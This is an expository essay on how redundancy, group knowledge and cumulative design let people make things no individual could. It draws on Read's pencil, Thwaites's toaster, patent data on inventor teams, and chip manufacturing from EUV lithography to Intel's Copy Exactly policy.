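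The calculation assumes that the parts fail independently and that each is right more often than wrong. If each failed 60% of the time, voting would raise the failure rate to about 65%. The calculation also assumes a perfect voter, but in a real machine the voter is another component that can fail. If it also fails 1% of the time, the whole arrangement fails about 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than a single part.

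Taking a vote among several voters only moves the problem to the last voter. The American mathematician Claude Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared this to the old question of who will watch the watchman, and described two solutions that von Neumann found.

In von Neumann's first solution, separate copies of the machinery do the same work, and the machine repeatedly compares their results by vote as the work proceeds. This stops errors from building up, but it cannot reduce the error rate below a minimum set by the components. It also requires an impractical number of parts. If every vote needs three independent copies of all the work before it, a chain of ten steps with a vote after each needs 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, copies of the first step. Shannon thought this solution was only of logical importance.

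The second solution carries each signal on a bundle of wires and has no final voter. A signal counts as "on" if nearly all its wires are on and "off" if very few are. At each stage, many small voters each read a few wires from one bundle and set one wire in the next. A voter that fails spoils only its own wire, and the other wires can outvote that wire at the next stage.

Even a bundle of three wires reduces errors. If a signal passes through a hundred parts in a row, and each has a 1% chance of reversing it, the signal comes out wrong about 43% of the time. With three wires and three equally unreliable voters at every stage, the majority of the wires comes out wrong only about 3% of the time. Shannon reports von Neumann's estimate that much larger bundles, using 60,000 times as many parts, would lower the failure rate to one in 10<sup>20</sup> with voters that fail once in 200 operations.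 A machine as complex and fast as the human brain could then run for a hundred years with about one error, even though its components would be far less reliable.

### What comparison cannot correct

Plates, screws and votes all become more accurate when people or machines compare imperfect ones and act on the disagreement, provided the comparison is sensitive enough to show the error. Holtzapffel recommended making three wooden straight-edges, correcting them against each other, and then using them to guide the filing of steel ones. Eventually the wood becomes too coarse a test, and the steel edges have to be corrected against each other. Colour has a similar limit, since it cannot reveal a gap thinner than the layer applied. The interferometer in the X-ray mirror project had random noise of about 0.3 nanometres, so a smaller error would be hard to distinguish from noise in a single reading.

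Materials set another limit. An iron plate can sag under its own weight, so Holtzapffel put ribs on the back. He also preferred Whitworth's idea of resting each plate on three points, because a plate on four feet bends differently whenever the bench is uneven. Plates also wear with use, so he advised keeping the best one aside and using it only to make or correct others. Ruling engines have to remain accurate the whole time they work. At MKS, the carriage that holds the diamond must keep its position to within a few nanometres for between a day and several weeks.

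Scraping three plates also requires patience. It takes much longer than filing three straight-edges, because a worker who cuts one spot too deep has to lower the rest of the surface to match. Holtzapffel warned that errors can return near the end, when the worker expects to be finished.

Comparing parts with each other cannot reveal some properties, such as their absolute size. Three plates can be used to make each other flat, but not to establish how long an inch is, and a perfectly even screw can still have threads that are all too wide. Whitworth showed a measuring machine at the Great Exhibition of 1851 that could in theory detect a difference of a millionth of an inch, but it still needed a standard length that people agreed on.

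Voting cannot detect an error that all the voters share. Similarly, three plates with the same twist fit each other perfectly until somebody turns one of them. Extra copies protect a machine against worn parts and chance failures, but not against its designer's misunderstanding of the task. If a chess program values knights too little, three copies of it will vote for the same bad move.

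## Products that no single person knows how to make

A worker who scrapes three iron plates flat can understand every step of the job, but other people smelted the iron and made the scraper. Most manufactured things depend in this way on people their makers never meet. A group can therefore make something none of its members could make alone. The best-known account of this is about a pencil.

### Read's pencil

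In *I, Pencil*, the American free-market campaigner Leonard Read (1958) claimed that no single person on earth knows how to make an ordinary pencil, although American factories were then producing about one and a half billion a year. He supported this by tracing a pencil's origins. The cedar grew in California and Oregon. The "lead" was a mixture of graphite from Ceylon and clay from Mississippi, baked for several hours at about 1,000°C. The eraser contained pumice from Italy and rapeseed oil that had reacted with sulphur chloride. Each material required tools, ships and railways that other people had made. Read even included the people who grew the loggers' coffee. He concluded that millions of people contributed, and that each of them, including the president of the pencil company, supplied only a tiny part of the know-how.

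Whether Read was right depends on where making a pencil begins. Plenty of people could make one from wooden slats, graphite rods and glue, but if the work includes growing the loggers' coffee, then by the same standard nobody knows how to make a sandwich either. His claim is most interesting when the maker starts with trees and ores and has to produce the same pencil, which would mean mastering forestry, ceramics, lacquer, brass and synthetic rubber. Probably nobody in 1958 had practised all of these trades, though Read's only evidence is the length of the list. A worse pencil would be easier to make, since someone could just push a lump of graphite into a split stick.

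Read found it still more astonishing that no "master mind" directed all this work. He was right that nobody directed or designed the whole supply network. A graphite miner in Ceylon took no orders from the pencil company and might never have seen a pencil. But people did design the pencil itself. One machine in the factory cut eight grooves in each slat and another laid the leads in them, so somebody had specified grooves that the leads would fit.

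Read concluded that governments should leave people's creative energies alone. This needs a further argument, because the number of people a job requires does not determine who should organise them. He pointed out himself that no individual has enough know-how to deliver a nation's mail, yet the post office he was criticising delivered it.

### Thwaites's toaster

Half a century later, a British design student, Thomas Thwaites, tried to make an electric toaster from raw materials. The idea came from a Douglas Adams novel whose hero, stranded among people without modern technology, finds that the most advanced thing he can make by himself is a sandwich. *The Toaster Project* (Thwaites, 2011) describes how he bought the cheapest toaster he could find, for £3.94, and took it apart. He counted 157 parts, which could be separated further into 404, and at least 38 materials. He decided to use only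 five: steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel.

Thwaites intended to use only the kinds of tools that existed before the Industrial Revolution, but he took a train to the iron mine. The mine had become a visitor attraction, and according to Usborne's *How to make a toaster* (2009), his ore came out of a display case. University textbooks did not explain how to get iron from a rock, so he followed a sixteenth-century treatise and built a furnace from a dustbin, a chimney pot and a leaf blower. The metal shattered when he hammered it. He then smelted ore in pieces the size of a ten-pence coin, using microwave ovens and ruining three. Usborne calls the product steel, but Thwaites said in Science Friday's *Searching For Meaning In A Cheap Toaster* (2011) that he had "just about managed iron" and could not make steel for a spring.

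He also had to compromise on the other materials. BP would not give him a jug of crude oil, and the plastic he made from potato starch cracked, so he melted down a baby seat and a tub that someone had dumped near his home. He got copper for the wires and plug pins by running mains electricity through water from an old Welsh mine. The heating element needed nickel, and Metropolis' *The Cost of Convenience* reports that he melted eleven commemorative Canadian coins to get it, which was against Canadian law. He drew the metal into wire on a machine in a jewellery department. He came closest to his original rules with the mica, which he cut out of a Scottish hillside with a penknife.

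Thwaites's work took nine months and 1,900 miles of travel, and cost £1,187.54, about 300 times the price of the toaster he was copying. The Victoria and Albert Museum's catalogue record, *The Toaster Project*, notes that this figure covers only his direct spending, so it leaves out his labour. The finished toaster had no timer or spring, and counts of its parts range from 23 to 28. When Thwaites first plugged it in, before an audience in Rotterdam, the heating element melted and the bread came out warm. The element lasted half a second according to Usborne, a few seconds according to Metropolis and about five according to Thwaites himself.

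The toaster is weaker evidence for Read's claim than it first appears. One beginner's failure does not show that nobody could succeed, and an experienced smith would surely have done better with the iron. Thwaites also lacked several things at once, so the result does not show which mattered most. He had written instructions for smelting and advice from a professor of mineral processing, but he told Science Friday that he lacked the skill for a process that was more art than science. Smelting, like running a chip factory, depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people can use and pass on by working together but cannot fully write down.

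Even with complete knowledge, one person might not have enough time to make such a product. In a comment on his own web page, *The Toaster Project* (2010), Thwaites mentions a friend's story about someone who has all the knowledge and skill needed to make a smartphone and is limited only by how fast a person can move. He doubts that one lifetime would be long enough. A group removes the limits of both knowledge and time, because its members can know different things and work at the same time.

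Thwaites admits on the same page that he "cheated quite a lot". He came to think that following the rules was impossible anyway, because he hadn't even made the shoes he wore to walk to the mines. Britt's interview with him, also titled *The Toaster Project*, quotes him asking whether he should have done the whole thing as a toddler, since by adulthood he had absorbed so much from other people. He would have had to start that young if "unaided" excludes even knowing the multiplication table.

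### How a group uses knowledge that its members lack

Each person in Read's network has to do the right thing without understanding most of the others' work. The economist Friedrich Hayek explained part of how this is possible in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the knowledge an economy needs exists only in incomplete and often contradictory pieces, scattered among many people. A committee of experts might collect the scientific part, but much of the knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle this week or which ship is sailing half empty. That knowledge is usually out of date by the time anyone could report it.

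In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Its price rises, so people who use tin start to economise. Some switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive too, and the people who use those adjust in turn. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though hardly any of them know why it is scarce. Hayek allowed that it was "just conceptually possible" for one mind with all the information to reach the same solution, but he thought that in practice no mind ever has all of it.

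Prices carry only some of the knowledge that a group needs. A plumber has reason to use less tin when its price is high, but he can't learn from the price how to join pipes without it. He usually gets that know-how in a product, such as a fitting that needs no solder, which he can use without learning how its designers arrived at it. Zuckerman (2011), in *Cesar Hidalgo on personbytes and knowledge networks*, reports a similar example from a talk by the physicist César Hidalgo. Dentists do not usually build their own tools, so a root canal depends on far more knowledge than the dentist has. Hayek had observed more generally that people constantly use formulas, symbols and rules they do not understand, and so benefit from knowledge they do not individually possess.

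A group can make a pencil if each member knows one step and enough about the neighbouring steps to hand the work over in the right condition. The sawyer has to know how thick the slats should be, but not why. The steps must also fit together, so people who between them know every pencil-making trade still cannot make a pencil until they agree on the size of the lead.

Hidalgo calls the most that one person can know a "personbyte". A product that requires ten personbytes of knowledge needs at least ten people, and in practice more, because they have to understand something of each other's work. If this shared understanding takes up a fifth of what each person can learn, each adds only 0.8 of a personbyte, and the job needs thirteen people. Firms have limits too. The CFA Institute's review of Hidalgo's book *Why Information Grows* explains his "firmbyte" as the point at which a firm does better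 to work with another firm than to develop everything itself.

The personbyte is useful for thinking about groups, but it is not a unit like the kilogram, because nobody can measure the knowledge needed for a root canal and people differ in how much they know. Hidalgo's argument depends only on the weaker claim that everyone can know only so much and that many products require more knowledge than that. Physics World, which also reviewed his book, gives the example of the aerospace industry, whose skills and habits are spread across so many people and places that perhaps no one understands it completely. Such an industry is hard to copy because a country that obtains the drawings still lacks most of the people who have those skills.

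### Jones's evidence from patents

If each person can learn only so much and knowledge keeps growing, we would expect each inventor to master a shrinking share of it. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones looked for signs of this in American patents. When there is more to learn, inventors can study for longer, or they can learn a narrower subject and work with people who know the rest.

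One of Jones's examples is the microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their plan into a working chip. According to the history that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

Jones used 2.1 million patents that the United States granted between 1975 and 1999, and took three measurements.

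- **Team size** was the number of inventors named on a patent. The average rose from 1.73 to 2.33, an increase of 35%. It rose in all 36 of the technical fields that he examined separately, and for every type of owner, including companies and governments.
- **Age at first invention** stood in for the length of an inventor's education. Among people who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35, it rose by 0.66 years, or about eight months, per decade.
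- **Specialisation** he judged by how often an inventor changed fields from one patent to the next. He used only people who invented alone, because a specialist in a team can appear to change fields when it is a colleague who supplies the new knowledge. The rate of switching fell steadily from 1975 to 1993.

The age figures are the least certain. Patents do not list dates of birth, so Jones matched names and postcodes with a public website and found a unique match for 56,281 of 224,152 inventors. He acknowledges that the matched inventors were not a random sample, though the trend hardly changed when he allowed for differences in field and team size.

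Teams might also have grown for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as cheaper telephone calls or a new habit of naming more colleagues on patents. Jones therefore compared fields as well as years. He estimated how much earlier knowledge a patent built on by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Fields whose patents built on more knowledge had larger teams and more specialized inventors. Cheaper telephone calls would not obviously produce that pattern, since calls became cheaper in every field.

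The age at first invention, however, was almost the same in every field. To explain this, Jones assumes that people choose careers partly for the income they expect, so fewer would enter a field that required many more years of study without better pay. Inventors in all fields therefore study for about the same number of years, and those in more demanding fields learn a smaller part of their subject. *The Burden of Knowledge*, Prusak's short commentary on Jones, mentions a friend who had to show a fair grasp of all organic chemistry to earn a doctorate in it. Thirty-five years later, the friend thought it would be folly to try to learn the whole field.

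An average of 2.33 inventors is far below Read's millions because a patent names only the people who devised something new, while Read counted everyone who helped produce an old and familiar object. Jones's figures are therefore better evidence about designers, and they suggest that even specifying a new machine increasingly takes more than one person.

### Whether anyone knows what the group knows

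If Hoff, Mazor and Faggin each understood only part of the work, it is unclear who knew how to make a microprocessor. The American philosopher John Hardwig raised a similar problem about scientific results in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). One of his examples was a physics paper with ninety-nine authors. No author had gathered all the evidence for its result, and some lacked the training to check the others' work.

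Philosophers have usually held that someone who knows a thing must have good evidence for it. If that is right, none of the ninety-nine knew the result of their own experiment. Hardwig thought it absurd to conclude that nobody knew it, because much of modern science would then not be knowledge. So either the group knew the result although no member did, or individual members knew it without having the evidence themselves, by relying on colleagues who had it.

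A later, more extreme example is the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large family of algebraic structures. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that they had finished it. Nielsen (2008), in *Science beyond individual understanding*, says that the proof took about 100 mathematicians and 500 journal articles, and that repairing one serious gap took another 1,300 pages. He contrasts this with Edwin Hubble's discovery in the 1920s that the universe is expanding, which Hubble could understand completely, including the telescope he used.

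Nielsen thinks a person can understand something without memorising its rote detail. Nobody has memorised the human genome, but some people understand every technique used to read it, and he considers that enough. The proof about groups is different because it contains too many distinct, deep ideas for one person to master. By this standard, a chip is not beyond one person's understanding just because it has 336 billion transistors. If they were all arranged in copies of one simple circuit, a student could quickly understand the whole chip.

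One problem with saying that groups know things is that a group has no mind apart from its members' minds. If ninety-nine physicists each held one piece of the evidence but had never met, it would be odd to say that together they knew the result. They seem to know it only after somebody puts the pieces together, and that person then seems to be an individual who knows the result by trusting the others. A group's membership also changes, and if the only person who understood the group's detector retires, it is hard to say whether the group has forgotten something.

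The other possibility, that people can know things without evidence, seems to make knowledge too easy, because it becomes difficult to tell knowledge from a lucky guess about whom to believe. The best answer is that trust can itself rest on evidence. A physicist may be unable to check a colleague's calculation but know that the colleague is well trained, has usually been right and works among people who would notice a mistake. Such evidence about a colleague is only as good as the checking, and Nielsen worries that peer review and repeat experiments work badly when an experiment is expensive and no one understands all of it.

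For scientific facts, relying on trusted colleagues seems the better account, since it describes what physicists do and does not require a group mind. It works less well for making things. A physicist can learn that a particle exists by taking a colleague's word for it, but testimony alone does not enable anyone to smelt iron. Thwaites had reliable testimony about smelting, and his iron still shattered. If no single person can make a pencil, then no individual knows how to make one, even at second hand. It is natural to say that the group has the ability, and this need not be mysterious. A crew can lift a piano that none of its members can lift alone, using only their combined strength.

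### Whether the group is the designer

A defender of the causal principle might welcome this conclusion and say that the group's members, like Hume's shipwrights, together had everything the product contains.

Most of Read's millions were not designers, however, since a logger in Oregon specified nothing about pencils. The designers of the first microprocessor were a much smaller group than the people who mined its metals and drove the lorries. Even for this smaller group, the defender's reply overlooks how the parts behave in combination. When each designer knows one part, the group has all the pieces of knowledge, but nobody may know how the parts will behave together until someone builds the machine and switches it on.

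Counting the group as the designer may also make the original question trivial, because everyone who contributed, together with their equipment, can make the machine and already has. We would also learn little about computer chips by asking whether one person could make a complex machine unaided, since the answer is no even for pencils and cheap toasters.

The question is not trivial when it concerns what the finished machine does. No individual can make a pencil alone, but a pencil only marks paper, which anyone can do with a burnt stick. A microprocessor does arithmetic faster than Hoff, Mazor and Faggin could have done it together, even with paper and unlimited time to prepare. Adding the miners and lorry drivers to the team would not help it finish a single long calculation, because each step needs the result of the last. The large number of people needed to make a machine is therefore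 no evidence of how well it performs.

Understanding a machine is also different from being able to make it. Cooperman (2023), in *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind*, reports that Kelly once expected most technology to stay simple but now thinks that no single person will be able to understand the most complex things in everyday use. Pencils had already reached that point in 1958 by Read's standard, while even a toaster has not by Nielsen's. One person can easily understand that a current heats a wire and that the wire browns the bread, and could specify every part of a toaster, but still be as unable as Thwaites to make one.

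### Designs that improve over generations

Many of the people whose knowledge goes into a product are dead. Thwaites learned about smelting from a book more than four centuries old, and Hume's carpenter copied a ship that generations of earlier shipwrights had improved. Researchers who study cultural evolution think this inheritance distinguishes people from most other animals. In *Why Culture Is Common, but Cultural Evolution Is Rare* (1996), the American anthropologist Robert Boyd and ecologist Peter Richerson observed that many animals learn from each other, but usually learn things an individual could have discovered alone. Human cultures accumulate changes until they include behaviour that no individual could invent, which is the criterion for cumulative culture.

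A kayak seems to be something that no single person could invent. Someone stranded in the Arctic with plenty of driftwood and sealskin would be very unlikely to invent one before freezing. But this criterion is hard to apply strictly, because nobody can give one person unlimited time and see what happens. In practice, "could not invent" means "could not invent in a lifetime, starting from what an untaught person knows", which combines a limit on time with a limit on knowledge.

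People disagree about how much the contributors have to understand. On one view, tools improve because people are good at working out causes. On the other, people copy what works and keep any change that helps, so a tool can become excellent without anyone knowing why. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested the second view with a wheel, in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*.

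The wheel rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. It had four spokes, each with a weight that participants could slide towards the hub or the rim to try to make the wheel reach the bottom as quickly as possible. The wheel is easier to set spinning when the weights are near the hub, but placing them unevenly can also give it an early push if it starts with the heavy side ready to fall. The best arrangement balances these two effects.

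Participants worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. The researchers tested understanding separately, by showing participants pairs of wheels and asking which would be faster. The wheels got faster along the chains, but the participants' understanding did not improve.

In a second set of chains, participants could also write down a theory of the wheel for the next person, but the wheels did not improve any faster. Most theories dealt with only one of the two causes, and people who inherited such a theory explored fewer arrangements. They came to understand that cause better and the other one worse.

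The experiment is good evidence that a design can improve while the people improving it understand it no better. It does not show that no individual could have produced the result. Each chain had twenty-five attempts, and one person with twenty-five attempts might have done just as well. Nor does it show that the participants were working blindly, since they could see that the wheel had to roll and that the weights mattered, and they chose which arrangements to try. A real kayak has far more features than a wheel with four sliding weights, so it is harder to understand but also harder to improve by luck.

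The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues argue that such experiments understate the importance of technical reasoning, the ability to think about how physical objects will affect each other. Even copying a tool takes some understanding, because the copier has to see which of its features matter. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), they repeated part of the wheel experiment and got a different result, in which understanding increased as the wheels got faster.

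The two results conflict about whether understanding grows along a chain, but even the second does not show that people must understand a design before they can improve it. They may understand a wheel better because they have inherited a good one to look at. Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that understanding is often partial. *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology* (2021), by Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood, reports that Hadza men in Tanzania, when questioned about the bows they make and hunt with, could explain some features of the design but not others. A bowyer might know why the wood must be dry, for example, but keep the traditional length only because it has always worked.

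## How a chip is made, and which steps no person could do by hand

A Hadza bowyer may not know why his bow has its traditional length, but he can make every part of it himself. Nobody can do that with a computer chip. Some steps need smaller or faster movements than a human body can make. Others need more arithmetic than anyone could finish, or more knowledge than one person has. People can share out the arithmetic and knowledge, but adding more people doesn't let any of them make smaller or faster movements.

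### From sand to a finished chip

Manufacturers make chips from silicon, which they extract from sand. Silicon conducts electricity less well than metal but better than rubber, and traces of other elements change how well it conducts, so engineers can make switches out of it. Stray atoms can ruin those switches. The University of Illinois' *Computer creation and supply chains* gives the expected purity as 99.999999999%, or at most one foreign atom in 100 billion. A cube of silicon a thousandth of a millimetre wide contains about 50 billion atoms, so two such cubes should have only one foreign atom between them. Refiners reach this purity by turning the silicon into a gas and back into a solid.

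They then melt it, touch a pure crystal to the surface and slowly pull the crystal out while turning it. More silicon solidifies onto it and forms a rod up to 30 centimetres thick, which they slice into thin discs called wafers. The Belgian research centre imec, in *How are microchips made?*, describes the main steps that follow:

1. A machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, for example by letting gases react on its surface.
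2. Another machine coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive material.
3. A lithography machine shines light through or off a mask that carries the pattern for one layer, and focuses a smaller image of it on the resist. With the more common kind of resist, a developing liquid then washes away the parts that the light reached.
4. Gases or liquid chemicals etch away the film wherever the resist has gone.
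5. Where the silicon itself has to conduct differently, a machine adds atoms of another element. This is called doping.

Factories repeat these steps many times, first to build the transistors and then the metal wiring that joins them. They also polish the wafer flat between many of the layers, because an image focused on the low places would be blurred on the high ones. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. Each layer must line up with the others to within nanometres.

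Finally, the factory tests the chips and cuts them apart with a diamond saw. A wafer may hold a few dozen large chips or thousands of small ones. Each chip that passes is mounted on a base that connects it to the rest of the computer and covered with a metal lid that carries heat away.

Counts of the steps vary widely. ASML's page gives hundreds, but *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an article for the same company, gives thousands. Both give three or four months for the work. The counts probably differ because of what each source treats as one step. If each of 100 layers takes ten operations, including cleaning and measuring, the total is a thousand. In a journal issue about its factories, the American chipmaker Intel (1998) reported more than 150 steps and several weeks of work.

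A person can do rough versions of some of these steps. A printmaker uses a resist and etches by hand when she coats a copper plate with wax, scratches a drawing through it and dips the plate in acid. But she could not scratch a line twelve nanometres wide. A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres thick and, according to imec, a fingernail grows about a nanometre every second.

### Printing with extreme-ultraviolet light

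Light can print such narrow lines, but how narrow depends on its wavelength. Engineers estimate the limit with this formula:

*R* = *k*<sub>1</sub> × *λ* / *NA*

*R* is the width of the narrowest line, and *λ* is the wavelength. *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the machine's optics can collect and focus. The factor *k*<sub>1</sub> depends on the rest of the process, such as the resist and the angle at which light reaches the mask. Its physical limit is 0.25, according to ASML.

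The limit exists because a mask with evenly spaced lines splits light into separate beams. The closer the lines, the wider the angle between neighbouring beams. The optics must collect at least two beams to form an image of the lines, since one beam produces only an even glow. If the light hits the mask straight on, one beam passes through the centre of the optics, and its neighbour can be no farther away than the edge. This makes *k*<sub>1</sub> equal to 0.5. If the light arrives at a slant, the two beams can pass through opposite edges, which makes the usable angle about twice as wide and halves *k*<sub>1</sub> to 0.25. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* includes slanted light among the methods chipmakers use to get closer to the limit.

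Extreme-ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* gives a numerical aperture of 0.33 for the company's earlier extreme-ultraviolet machines and 0.55 for its latest. If a factory can get *k*<sub>1</sub> down to 0.3, the narrowest lines are:

0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres  
0.3 × 13.5 / 0.55 ≈ 7 nanometres

The narrower line is about thirty silicon atoms across. Older machines use 193-nanometre light and put water between the lens and the wafer to reach an aperture of up to 1.35. With the same *k*<sub>1</sub>, they can print lines of about 43 nanometres. Chipmakers can make finer patterns with these machines by processing one layer in several passes, but this adds steps.

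Producing enough light at 13.5 nanometres is difficult. Inside the machine, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin at 70 metres a second. Each is about 30 micrometres wide, according to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. A weak laser pulse flattens the droplet into a disc, which gives a second, stronger pulse a larger target. The second pulse turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons, and the plasma gives off the light. ASML puts the temperature at about 500,000 degrees, although World of Photonics, a trade fair's website, gives 220,000.

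The machine does this 50,000 times a second, so the droplets are 1.4 millimetres apart. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a flash, and in that time 10,000 droplets go past.

Air and glass absorb extreme-ultraviolet light, so the machine works in a near vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mask is also a mirror. Each mirror has more than 100 thin layers. One layer reflects very little, but the layers are spaced so that their reflections reinforce each other at 13.5 nanometres and not at most other wavelengths. The largest mirrors are a metre across and smooth to within tens of picometres (trillionths of a metre), which is less than the width of an atom. ASML compares this to a mirror the size of Germany with no bump higher than a millimetre.

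The machine prints through a narrow slit of light, so the mask and wafer move past it in opposite directions. The pattern on the mask is larger than its image, so the mask must travel farther in the same time. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* says the mask accelerates at 15 times the acceleration of gravity and the wafer at 5 times. Sensors measure the wafer's position about 20,000 times a second, to within about 60 picometres, so that motors can correct it. The light warms the optics and slightly distorts them, and thousands of small actuators adjust them to compensate.

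Extra time would not help a person do any of these steps by hand. In 10,000 years, someone could draw many transistors, but could not hit a single droplet or hold a wafer still to within the width of an atom.

### Printing billions of transistors at once

Blackwell, the NVIDIA processor before Rubin, has 208 billion transistors. A person placing one a second would take about 6,600 years. A lithography machine is much faster because it prints a whole pattern at once. ASML's machines can print a pattern in almost 100 places on a wafer and process as many as 275 wafers an hour, which works out to more than seven patterns a second.

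Blackwell consists of two pieces of silicon, each as large as a machine can print in one exposure, so a single exposure can print one layer of about 104 billion transistors. At ASML's top speed, printing 100 layers would take only about 13 seconds for each piece. Other steps take up most of the months a chip spends in the factory.

A printing press has the same advantage over a scribe, since a page with a thousand words takes no longer to print than a page with ten. The 6,600 years are a fair estimate of how long the work would take by hand, but the designers had to specify less than that figure suggests. NVIDIA says that Rubin contains 224 streaming multiprocessors, which are units of the same kind, so designers can work out one and repeat it.

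### Masks that nobody could draw

A lithography machine copies the pattern on a mask imperfectly. Light spreads as it passes the edges of the pattern, so corners come out rounded and lines short. Nearby shapes also affect each other. Mask makers therefore distort the pattern so that these errors produce the shapes they want. Li notes that the mask may look different from what it prints.

The usual method is optical proximity correction. A program simulates what a mask would print, compares the result with the intended pattern, moves the edges of the mask's shapes and runs the simulation again.

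Suppose two neighbouring lines both print 6 nanometres too short. Lengthening either line on the mask by 1 nanometre lengthens its own print by 1 and its neighbour's by 0.2, so lengthening both by 6 makes both prints 1.2 too long. Shortening both by 1.2 then leaves them 0.24 too short, and the next correction leaves them about 0.05 too long. Each round reduces the error to a fifth of its previous size, and the total correction approaches the right value of 5 nanometres.

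Anyone could do this sum by hand, but if a layer had ten billion edges, correcting one a minute would take a person about 19,000 years for each round. In a real mask, each edge also has many neighbours, and the effect of moving it is harder to calculate.

In inverse lithography, a program starts from the intended print and calculates the whole mask that would produce it. The mask can have curved edges where the intended shape has straight ones, and extra marks that are too small to print but make nearby shapes print more sharply.

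The program cannot try every possible mask, because even a tiny patch divided into 100 by 100 squares, each either clear or dark, has 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible patterns, a number with 3,011 digits. It uses the physics of light to calculate which small changes would improve the print. Like Ashby's problem with a thousand components, the task is manageable only because it has a structure that a method can use.

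Chipmakers can also adjust how light falls on the mask. Technicians once shaped the beam by inserting an optical part by hand. ASML's longer-wavelength machines now have an array of 4,000 mirrors that a computer can control individually, and its extreme-ultraviolet machines have a similar device.

Computing a mask takes more arithmetic than one person can do, but a crowd could divide much of it among themselves. Like the clerk who works through a chess program by hand, they could produce the right mask even though none of them could draw it just by looking at the intended pattern.

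### A thousand chances to fail

To make a working chip, a factory has to do nearly every step correctly on the same wafer. Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. If each of a thousand steps succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the failures are independent, the yield is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. Raising the success rate to 99.99% raises the yield to about 90%. At a 99% success rate, which would be good for a person in most jobs, only about four chips in 100,000 would work.

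Real failures are not fully independent, since a speck of dust may spoil one chip but a wrong temperature can spoil a whole wafer. Intel's journal gives separate figures for the two kinds of loss. Its estimates for 1975 are that 40% of wafers got through the factory and 40% of the chips on those wafers worked, or 16% overall. For 1997, the figures are 90% and 85%, or about 76% overall.

If the 1997 process had 150 steps, the average step succeeded about 99.8% of the time. A thousand steps at the same rate would give a yield of about 17%. To match the 1997 yield, each of the thousand steps would have to fail nearly seven times less often.

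People shed dust, which is a problem in chipmaking. Most chipmakers use rooms with no more than ten particles between 100 and 200 nanometres wide in a cubic metre of air, and none larger. A clean, modern hospital has about 10,000 dust particles per cubic metre, according to ASML. Workers wear suits that cover them, and robots carry the wafers between machines. Adding more people to do the work by hand would bring in more dust.

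Factories also inspect wafers during production so that one fault does not ruin weeks of output. In Intel's journal, Sanjiv Mittal and Peter McNally consider a manufacturing process that takes six weeks. If nobody checks the wafers until the end, a fault could affect six weeks of output before anyone notices it. Five inspection points reduce that to one week but add about two and a half days to the process.

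Inspectors used to look for defects through microscopes, but they could examine only a small area and their results depended on their skill. One automatic method compares each chip with its neighbours and counts any difference as a defect. Like Whitworth's comparison of iron plates, it misses any fault that all the pieces being compared share.

### Copying what nobody fully understands

Engineers write down the settings for each step in a recipe, but Intel found in the 1980s that this was not enough for another factory to make the same chip. Craig Barrett, who ran Intel's manufacturing and later became chairman, recalled in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009) that six factories supposedly used the same technology but had different equipment and recipes. He said that moving a product between them was "next to impossible".

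Yields fell whenever Intel moved a new technology or product into manufacturing, and took time to recover. Staff called this the "Intel U", after its shape on a graph. Chip History's *Craig Barrett* adds that they called a costly problem with these moves "refsnart", which is "transfer" spelled backwards.

Intel responded with a policy called Copy Exactly, which required engineers to reproduce everything that might affect the process unless copying it was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. When Barrett told 21 senior managers that they were losing much of their independence, one asked whether they could vote. He said yes, but that he had 22 votes. Intel's factories eventually had the same paint and floor tiles.

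Intel's engineers had learned that apparently trivial details could matter. Chris McDonald, who described the policy in the company's journal, wrote that air pressure and the temperature of rinsing water had become important as chips got smaller. The length of a hose that cooled an electrode once had a catastrophic effect.

McDonald also discussed an engineer who wants to use a different pump, with fewer bends in its pipe, and promises to keep the pressure the same. Intel's answer was no, because the two pumps might give the same result under ideal conditions but behave differently while the pressure was changing or as they aged.

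Engineers also could not correct a mismatch by adjusting some other setting. If a film came out too thin, leaving it in the machine longer might give the right thickness but alter a property that nobody was measuring. They had to find the difference from the original factory and remove it.

Fewer differences also make faults easier to find. If two factories differ in twenty ways, and a fault may depend on any combination of them, there are 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) combinations to consider, compared with four if the factories differ in two ways. In one case, Intel found a subtle fault in a chip's metal lines. Because engineers had copied nearly everything else, there were only two possible causes, and within a week they traced the fault to a typing error in a recipe. McDonald thought the old approach would have taken many weeks.

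Before Copy Exactly, a reliability problem delayed one new factory and a new product by three months, and yields took about a year to match the original factory's. With Copy Exactly, two new factories making a later generation of chips matched the original factory's yield from the start. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, similarly concluded from an earlier Intel process that uncontrolled innovation by engineers could limit output.

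Both accounts come from Intel, which was also improving its factories in other ways at the time, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from copying. The hose and the typing error are better evidence about the limits of understanding, because they show that engineers could run a process successfully without knowing which details it depended on. This does not mean the details were beyond understanding, since the engineers found them once something went wrong.

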